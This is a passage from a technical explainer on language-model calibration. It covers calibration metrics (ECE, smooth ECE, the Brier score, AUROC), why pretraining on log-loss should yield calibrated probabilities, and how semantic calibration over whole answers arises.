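# Calibration in Language Models: How Pretraining Produces It and Post-Training Degrades It

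## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over many thousands of alternatives. A chatbot writes a reply by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. A model is calibrated when its probabilities, or other measures of confidence that researchers derive from the model, match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

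The probabilities start out as raw scores called logits, one per token. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results sum to one. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution before sampling by setting a temperature T. Each logit is divided by T before the softmax. At T = 1, samples follow the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, T = 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and T = 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Temperature doesn't change the model's weights, but it affects any confidence that researchers measure by sampling.

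Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the network adjusts its weights on a very large body of text to lower the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably follow requests. The reason to expect a base model to be calibrated is that a forecaster gets the lowest average log-loss by reporting true probabilities.

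Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, usually through a combination of methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies log-loss again, this time to example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements of which response is better, then trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when a check finds the answer correct, as with a maths problem that has a known solution. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that SFT keeps the loss of pretraining while RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise something else, so the theoretical case for calibration does not extend to those three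 methods.

### The weather forecaster

Calibration is much older than language models. Meteorologists were compiling tables of forecast reliability by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). The definition that machine learning papers tend to cite comes from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), which imagines a long run of rain forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days given a probability close to 30%, and the same match holds at every other value.

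Checking calibration requires only the record of forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Dawid also noted that a forecaster who quotes the long-run rate of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are not necessarily good.

For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

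$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. Given 100 predictions at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. If fewer are right the model is overconfident, and if more are right it is underconfident. The condition holds or fails relative to some set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on trivia and badly off on competition mathematics.

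### Three places to read confidence

A weather forecaster quotes one number. With a language model there are at least three numbers that could play that role.

Option probability is the simplest measure of a model's confidence. The prompt shows a multiple-choice question with lettered options and ends in "Answer:". The researcher then records the probability the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, expected calibrated responses only if the model sees the options before choosing, because otherwise the probability is split between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

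The answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, so a model's confidence can be measured by how often its sampled responses give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, mostly using a second language model, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. Calibration measured this way is called semantic calibration, and it is tested on the most common answer to each question.

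Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly confident". The model generates this statement as text, so a written "90%" need not match the probability of the answer's own tokens or how often the model would give the same answer if asked repeatedly.

A model can therefore be calibrated in one of these senses and not in another. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They presented each option in turn and measured the model's confidence in it in three ways. The first was P(True), a method related to option probability in which the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct and the researcher reads the probability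 of the token for "true". In the second, the model wrote a percentage, and in the third it chose from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 3 percentage points with P(True), 17 with the written percentage and 27 with the phrases. Some of the 27-point gap may come from the researchers' conversion of phrases into numbers ("somewhat high" became 0.67), but that conversion cannot explain the difference between P(True) and the written percentage.

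### Putting a number on miscalibration

A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

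$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and M, the number of bins, is usually 10 or 15. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

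Because ECE uses bins, a small change in confidence can change it sharply. If a model gives 50% confidence to each of 100 answers and half are right, its ECE is zero. If its confidence shifts to 49% on the right answers and 51% on the wrong ones, with a bin edge at 50%, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is 0.51, and so the ECE is 0.51. Błasiok and Nakkiran designed smooth ECE to remove this kind of jump. It replaces the bins with a weighted average over neighbouring confidence values, with weights that decrease with distance along a bell curve, so the answers at 49% and 51% largely cancel out. An algorithm sets the width of the curve from the data. On one dataset that they plot, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138.

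The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The model in the worked example scores 0.245. If it had given its first hundred answers 70% confidence instead of 90%, it would have scored 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. In the example, reporting 65% for all 200 answers brings the ECE to zero but gives a Brier score of 0.2275, slightly worse than the 0.225 for reporting 70% on the first hundred and 60% on the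 rest.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

That loophole exists because ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

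Three invented models, each answering 100 questions, show that accuracy, calibration and discrimination can come apart completely:

| Confidence and results | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on every answer, 30 right | 30% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer, 95 right | 95% | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 98% on 20 right answers, 92% on 80 wrong ones | 20% | 0.73 | 1 |

The last model has a very poor ECE, but discarding its answers with confidence below 95% leaves only correct ones. Its fault is also the easiest to fix, because rescaling its confidence scores while preserving their order can calibrate them without changing AUROC. This kind of rescaling cannot make the other two models rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

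Real systems show a milder split between accuracy and calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples (a form of answer frequency) on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. This can happen because the Brier score, by an old identity from meteorology, equals reliability (a squared calibration gap), minus resolution (how far accuracy in the different bins departs from overall accuracy), plus a term that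 depends only on overall accuracy. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution. Stated confidence mostly stayed near the average accuracy of 28%, much like a forecaster who always quotes the long-run rate of rain. This is a small preprint on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and Ghosh and colleagues appear to have recalibrated the scores before comparing them, so the reversal between ECE and Brier score is more useful than the size of the ECEs, which means little.

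### Why ECEs from different studies rarely compare

ECE depends on which predictions are scored, a choice that papers often mention only in passing. Suppose a model puts 70% on one option and 10% on each of the other three on every question, and its top option is right half of the time. Scoring only the top option gives an ECE of 0.20. Scoring all four adds three predictions per question at 10% confidence. If the correct answers that the model missed are spread evenly over those three options, each is right one time in six, a gap of 0.067. The pooled ECE is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10, half the former value for the same outputs. Because the probabilities sum to one, the 0.20 excess on the top option is matched by a total shortfall of 0.20 on the others, and averaging the combined 0.40 over four predictions gives 0.10.

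Conventions can differ even within a single paper. Kadavath and colleagues pool all options in their calibration charts but compute ECE from the most likely option alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options in their experiment on option probabilities, but their results don't fit that description. They report 58% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over all four options could not exceed about 0.32 if the probabilities sum to one. If only the chosen option were scored, a model that put all its probability on one option would score 0.42, so their option-probability results are almost certainly chosen-answer scores.

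The choice of bins has a smaller effect on the ECE. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used bins holding equal numbers of predictions, and the number of bins varies from paper to paper. The effect is largest for stated confidence, because models repeat the same few round numbers. In Dai and Wang's *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated on MMLU clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

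The prompt matters far more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open post-trained models on four question sets. It held fixed each model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right, then computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding text. This token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The same answers went from mostly underconfident to overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The change of prompt moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it switched which of the two was better calibrated. A stricter rule for marking answers correct moved that difference by 0.181 when the token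 confidence came from the bare question, and a different formula for ECE moved it by at most 0.027.

Changing the prompt had less effect on multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, moving the ECE difference by no more than 0.057 for four of the five models. Stated confidence also depends on the format in which it is requested. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number, as a verbal label and as a decision to answer or pass, no two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25.

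Calibration figures for different models are hard to compare, partly because developers do not publish them under a common protocol. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report did show how post-training had affected calibration, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. The figures for current models therefore come mostly from outside groups that use different prompts and scoring rules, so an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another may describe equally calibrated models. It is much safer to compare a base model with its post-trained version when the same people test both on the same questions with the same scoring.

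## Why should training on log-loss produce calibrated probabilities?

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the next token, and never compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Log-loss still gives a reason to expect calibration because it is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that in some context the next token follows a true distribution p, and the model forecasts q. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, the expected log-loss is

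$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[-\ln q(y)\bigr] = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of } p} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The forecast has no effect on the entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and therefore

$$-\text{KL} = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) = \sum_y q(y)-\sum_y p(y) \le 0,$$

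where the sums run over the tokens that p allows. Equality holds only if q(y) = p(y) for every token, so the true distribution is the unique best forecast.

A model that reached this optimum in every context would reproduce the distribution of its training text exactly, and it would be calibrated. No real model comes close to that, so the proof alone doesn't explain why real models should be calibrated.

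### What a model gains by correcting its confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If these are yes/no questions and the model always puts 70% on "yes", its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696 nats. If it put 60% on "yes" instead, its average loss would be about 0.673. The difference of 0.023 is the KL divergence between the two forecasts. The overconfident model also does slightly worse than one that always puts 50% on "yes", which has an average loss of 0.693.

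The model can make this correction without learning anything new about the questions. Moving every forecast from 70% to 60% requires only a rule that maps one level of confidence to another, and this calibrates the model on this group. Reducing the loss further would require knowledge that the model may lack. Suppose half the group are history questions, where "yes" is right 90% of the time, and half are geography questions, where it is right 30% of the time. A model that told the two apart and forecast 90% and 30% would have an average loss of 0.468.

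The gain from correcting miscalibration shrinks roughly with the square of the error. A model that assigns a probability of 61% when the right figure is 60% incurs only about 0.0002 nats of extra loss per question, about a hundredth of the extra loss at 70%. Log-loss therefore creates a clear incentive to remove large miscalibration but very little incentive to remove the last percentage point.

The correction also doesn't change the model's accuracy, because "yes" is still the more likely answer at 60%. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see no benefit.

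### The slope of the loss is the calibration gap

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a short calculation that applies to a whole language model. They treat the model as a probability distribution p̂ over a set of plausible strings, such as documents, and the training text as samples from another distribution p. They then define A as the set of strings that the model gives a probability above some threshold. They set the threshold to one divided by the number of plausible strings that contain errors, which matters for their result on made-up answers, but the calculation works at any threshold.

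Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, leave the other strings alone, and divide everything by a constant so that the probabilities again sum to one. That constant is s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A), where p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to A. Each string in A now has a log-probability that is higher by ln s, and every string has a log-probability that is lower by the log of the constant. Strings in A make up a share p(A) of the training text, so the expected loss becomes

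$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\bigr).$$

Differentiating with respect to s gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = -\frac{p(A)}{s} + \frac{\hat p(A)}{s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)}, \qquad \left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A).$$

Kalai and colleagues use δ for the size of that slope, |p̂(A) − p(A)|, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives its high-probability strings and how often those strings occur in the training text. If δ is not zero, some s other than 1 lowers the loss.

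Suppose, as in the yes/no example, that a model puts 70% of its probability on A when A makes up 60% of the text. The slope of the loss is 0.1 at s = 1, so the loss falls as s decreases, reaching its minimum at s = 0.643, where the model's share for A is exactly 60%. The total reduction is again 0.023 nats, because it depends only on the model's initial share for A and A's share of the text.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimization should make δ small for any class of language models powerful enough to approximate such a rescaling. The conclusion requires only that training has reached a point where rescaling no longer lowers the loss, so it applies even to models far from the best possible one.

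But a small δ is a weak guarantee. A model that gives every plausible string the same probability has a δ of zero, because no string lies above the threshold. Errors can also cancel. For example, a weather forecaster might say 90% on some days and 70% on equally many others, when it rains on 80% of the days in both groups. Across all days with a forecast above 60%, the expected number of rainy days matches the actual number, yet the ECE is 0.10. Raising the threshold to 80% would reveal the error, because only the 90% days would remain. As Kalai and colleagues point out, δ at one threshold is weaker than ECE, and a full account of calibration has to consider adjustments at every level of confidence.

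### Local loss optimality

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines an adjustment to a forecast of a yes/no outcome as any function κ that takes the model's forecast and returns a new one. Because κ depends only on the forecast, not on the question, it can turn every 70% into 60% but cannot treat history and geography questions differently.

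They show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. The proof works for any loss that is minimized in expectation only by forecasting the true probability. When a calibrated model forecasts 70%, the outcome occurs in 70% of those cases, so any other single forecast for the group would raise the expected loss. If the model is not calibrated, then at some levels of confidence the outcome occurs at a different rate from the forecast, and replacing the forecast with the actual rate lowers the loss. The condition that no such adjustment lowers the loss is called local loss optimality. It differs from a local minimum, where small changes to the network's weights no longer help.

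An arbitrary adjustment could change a forecast of 70.0% to 60% and one of 70.1% to 95%, and a neural network is unlikely to learn such jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only adjustments in which the amount added to the forecast changes no faster than the forecast itself (a 1-Lipschitz function). The post-processing gap, or pGap, is the largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment can achieve.

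They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, smCE, which is a different quantity from the smooth ECE described earlier. Take the outcome minus the forecast, multiply it by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies gradually with the forecast, and average over all cases. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. For a model that always says 70% and is right 60% of the time, it is 0.1. For squared error, the loss behind the Brier score, the result is

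$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

The left-hand inequality means that a miscalibrated model can always be improved by adjusting its forecasts. Suppose the weights w give an average of β. Adding β times the weight to every forecast changes the mean squared error by −2β² + β²·E[w²]. Since no weight exceeds 1 in size, the error falls by at least β². Clipping the new forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error. In the example, the gain is 0.1² = 0.01, which takes the squared error from 0.25 to 0.24.

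For log-loss, Błasiok and colleagues apply the adjustment to the logit instead of the probability, limit its size to 4, and use a slightly stricter version of smCE. The bounds become 2 smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 smCE. For instance, if no gradual adjustment could lower a model's log-loss by more than 0.001 nats, its smooth calibration error would be at most about 0.022. Because smCE is squared in the lower bound, the calibration error can be noticeable even when adjustment could lower the loss only slightly.

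The theorem covers only outcomes with two possible values, though Błasiok and colleagues expect it to generalize, and Nakkiran and colleagues later extended it to whole answers. It also concerns the expected loss over the whole data distribution, not the loss on a particular training set. Błasiok and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification for language models, many of which see each training document only once. Most importantly, the theorem links calibration to local loss optimality but does not prove that training reaches local loss optimality. Błasiok and colleagues call the connection to real networks heuristic.

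Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, can be badly miscalibrated even when it is fitted to minimise log-loss. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case with a single input x. For one class, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and for the other, between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally likely, and outside that range the class is certain. The best-fitting curve rises smoothly, from 50% at x = 0 to about 81% at x = 1 and higher beyond that. Forecasts between 50% and 81% therefore come true only half the time, and forecasts above 81% always do. A curve with steps at −1 and 1 would have a lower loss, but logistic regression cannot produce that shape. It could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 50% everywhere, but its loss would be higher.

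A few extra layers let a deep network approximate any gradual adjustment of its output. Błasiok and colleagues offer several reasons to think that training makes use of this ability. If adding a layer to a leading model would noticeably improve its test loss, its developers would probably have added one. Błasiok and colleagues also suggest, speculatively, that gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, may find such adjustments easily.

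They also prove a version for an idealised training method that minimises squared error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If any adjustment to the model adds at most one unit, then no adjustment can lower the squared error by more than λ, because the method would otherwise have chosen the adjusted model. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ. It is an open question whether ordinary training behaves like this method.

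### Image classifiers had the same loss and were often overconfident

Image classifiers are a good test because developers usually train them on log-loss too. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories) and 5.5% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet (1,000 categories). Both errors are larger than we should see if log-loss were enough to produce calibration.

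Dividing each network's logits by a single temperature, chosen to minimise log-loss on images held out from training, reduced the ECE to 1.3% and 1.9%. The argument failed for these networks because they were not locally loss-optimal on new images, where adjusting one number could lower the loss. They could still have been close to optimal on the images they were trained on.

Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss only by raising its confidence. If it is right on all of its training images and almost 100% confident, it is well calibrated on them, but it will be wrong on some new images with the same confidence. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log-loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. They describe the network as sacrificing the quality of its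 probabilities to gain accuracy, although they do not claim to have established a cause.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* by training networks to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of several million small images. In one condition, the network made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, while in the other it saw new images on every pass, up to a million in total.

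A small vision transformer trained on repeated images was well calibrated at first. Before the thousandth training step, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, while its test error was above 20%. It then became overconfident. By the end, its ECE on the training images had gone to zero, but its test ECE was close to its test error rate, as one would expect of a model that is almost certain of everything. With fresh training images, the test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of error rates. In several network designs that Carrell and colleagues trained on repeated images, the gap in ECE between training and test images stayed smaller than the gap in error rate throughout training.

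Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between language models and image classifiers to when developers stop training. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because they care about the error rate, which can keep improving. Pretraining also uses so much text that most passages are new to the model, so its loss on the next batch is practically a test loss. Błasiok and colleagues give this as the reason that current models should be close to optimal on both training and test data.

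The evidence is good for only part of this explanation. The experiment with fresh images shows that repeated data can cause overconfidence, but it used small images and few categories. Carrell and colleagues state their general claims informally, and Nakkiran and colleagues assert the difference in stopping habits without testing it. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would train a language model on a small corpus for many passes, continuing after the held-out loss starts to rise, and track its calibration.

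Stopping at the lowest held-out loss does not guarantee the best calibration either. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates the loss into calibration error and refinement error, and only calibration error can be removed by adjusting the forecasts later. The two reach their minimums at different points in training, so the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. If calibration error reaches its minimum first, stopping at the lowest loss produces a model that discriminates better but is somewhat less calibrated than it was earlier in training.

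Later image classifiers complicate the explanation further. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Several recent families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the models Guo and colleagues had studied. Within one family, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. For one of these models, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the overfitting account. Differences between families remained, however, and Minderer and colleagues concluded that network architecture is a major factor.

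This evidence against the overfitting account is weaker than it looks. After pretraining, the models in the comparison received further training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, so they could still overfit at that stage, however large the pretraining set was. Temperature scaling also removes average overconfidence, which is the kind of error that overfitting produces, so the near-identical scaled figures cannot rule out overfitting. Still, a developer's choice of data and stopping point does not seem to explain everything about a classifier's calibration, and there is no reason to assume it does for language models.

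### Calibrated to the training text

Even a model that reached local loss optimality would have it only on its training distribution, and calibration over a large mixture of text does not imply calibration on each part. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to its answers on two equally common kinds of question, and is right on 80% of one kind and 60% of the other, is calibrated only on the two combined. An adjustment that used the kind of question as well as the confidence would lower the loss, and a large network can probably represent one. But the gain depends on how common each kind is. If the questions with 60% accuracy made up one in a million training examples, correcting the confidence on them would lower the average loss by only about 0.00000002 nats.

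Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires local loss optimality on each test set, for example on trivia alone. They assume that this holds when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. The argument does not apply to questions unlike anything in the corpus, though calibration may still carry over to them. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened on altered or unusual images, but only slowly in some recent model families, and that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on such images, which log-loss on the original images does not explain.

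Log-loss also compares the model's forecasts with text, not facts. Suppose that 80% of the passages that ask how much of the brain people use give the popular answer of 10%, and the rest correct the myth. The forecast with the lowest expected loss puts 80% on the wrong answer, which exactly matches the text. Across many questions of this kind, a model would be 80% confident in answers that are almost always factually wrong.

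TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions about common human misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on it because its answer key does not follow the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues assume for simplicity that the training text contains no errors, but they note that real corpora contain many, which base models can reproduce. A base model's probabilities can therefore match the truth only as far as its training text does.

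## Why would whole answers be calibrated when only single tokens are trained?

The log-loss does not account for meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but they start with different tokens. If the next token in the training text is "Paris", putting probability on "It's" raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on "Rome". So there is no obvious reason why the total probability of all the strings that mean Paris should match how often Paris is the right answer.

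A model can be calibrated on single tokens without being calibrated on whole answers. Suppose half the questions on a test take one-word answers, and on these the model gives its top answer a probability of 60% but is right 50% of the time. On the other half, it puts 60% on its top answer as the first token and 30% on "It's", which always leads to the same answer. The true answers to these questions start with the model's top answer 70% of the time and with "It's" 20% of the time. Across all the questions, the model's top first token has a probability of 60% and is correct 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the model's confidence in the meaning of its answer is 90% on the second half, once both wordings are counted. It is 60% only on the one-word questions, where the model is right half the time.

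Training on single tokens also trains the model's probabilities for whole strings. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so the token losses sum to the log-loss of the whole string. If the model gives "It's" 40% and then "Paris" 75%, the losses are 0.916 and 0.288 nats, which sum to 1.204, or −ln 0.30. A model that matched the true distribution of strings would be calibrated however the strings were grouped, for example by the answer they give. This doesn't explain why an imperfect model would be calibrated.

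### Grouping strings by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, extend local loss optimality from yes/no forecasts to whole answers. They start from a function B that takes a question x and a complete response z and returns the group k to which the response belongs. The model's probability for a group is the sum over its strings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "It's Paris" 30%, the group of answers meaning Paris has 70%. The largest group's probability is the model's semantic confidence, which is estimated by sampling. A slightly earlier paper, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), defined an equivalent measure to study how temperature affects it.

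The definition allows B to group responses by length or first letter as well as by meaning. A model might be calibrated over some groupings and not others, and the theory has to explain which.

### Calibration over groups is local loss optimality

Take all the questions on which the model's semantic confidence is c, and let a be the share of them on which the true answer falls in the model's top group. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top group by a factor e^τ and rescale all strings so that the probabilities again sum to one. "Paris" and "It's Paris" change by the same factor, so the model's preference between the two wordings stays as it was. The expected loss changes by

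$$\ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau.$$

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, the calibration gap. The curve is convex, so leaving the probabilities alone is best exactly when c = a. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best τ is −0.44. It lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per answer, the same gain as in the yes/no example.

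Kalai and colleagues' calculation has the same form, but they rescaled all strings above a probability threshold. Here the rescaled strings share a meaning, and τ can differ at each confidence level, so overconfidence at 90% cannot cancel underconfidence at 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any B, a model is calibrated over the groups of B if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. For log-loss, this version has the same constants as the yes/no theorem of Błasiok and colleagues. These results are rigorous, but they only turn the question of whether a base model is calibrated over meanings into the question of whether pretraining has already made all the adjustments that would help.

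### The model has to predict its own answer

A language model cannot directly rescale a finished string, because it writes one token at a time. To have the same effect, it has to multiply the probability of each candidate for the next token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescale, where g is the probability that the response will end up in the top group if it continues with that token.

Suppose the model opens with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 40% and "Rome" 20%, and that "It's" leads to Paris three times in four. Its confidence in Paris is 70%, and multiplying the odds of Paris by e^τ = 0.643 would lower that to 60%. At the first token, "Paris" falls to 34%, "It's" falls only to 39%, and "Rome" rises to 27%. "It's" falls less because g, the chance that the answer will be Paris, is 0.75 after "It's" and 1 after "Paris". After "It's", the same rule lowers "Paris" from 75% to 66%.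 The new total for Paris is 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.66, or 60%.

So the model can correct its confidence in a meaning only if it can tell, at each point in the response, which meaning its answer is likely to have. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the adjusted probabilities if the values of g are available. The theorem shows that a network could represent this circuit, but not that training would find it.

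The argument also assumes, following Błasiok and colleagues, that almost no easily learned improvement remains after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues support this assumption with a 2024 theorem that Nakkiran proved with Błasiok and others. Under this theorem, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments. Real pretraining does not minimise the loss exactly, so the theorem supports the assumption without proving it.

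According to the theory, a base model should be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across meanings, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. For example, a model asked for the capital of France can plausibly predict before its first token that it will probably say Paris, but it may have no idea what answer it will give to a long calculation. This condition simplifies the theorem, which concerns every point in the response and not just the start, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the start is probably the hardest point to predict from. Researchers can test the condition without an answer key, although they need one to measure calibration itself.

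The argument covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. If a model gives Paris 70%, the theory does not predict that the other 30% is divided correctly between Rome and Lyon. The equivalence with local loss optimality still holds for the full distribution over groups, but Nakkiran and colleagues think it involves too many adjustments for a model to learn from data.

### Direct answers from base models were calibrated

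Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and post-trained open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Gemini appears in place of Gemma in the paper's main text, but its list of models includes Gemma and not Gemini.

The four question sets were GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and put five worked examples in every prompt. They asked for answers in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for math only, after step-by-step reasoning.

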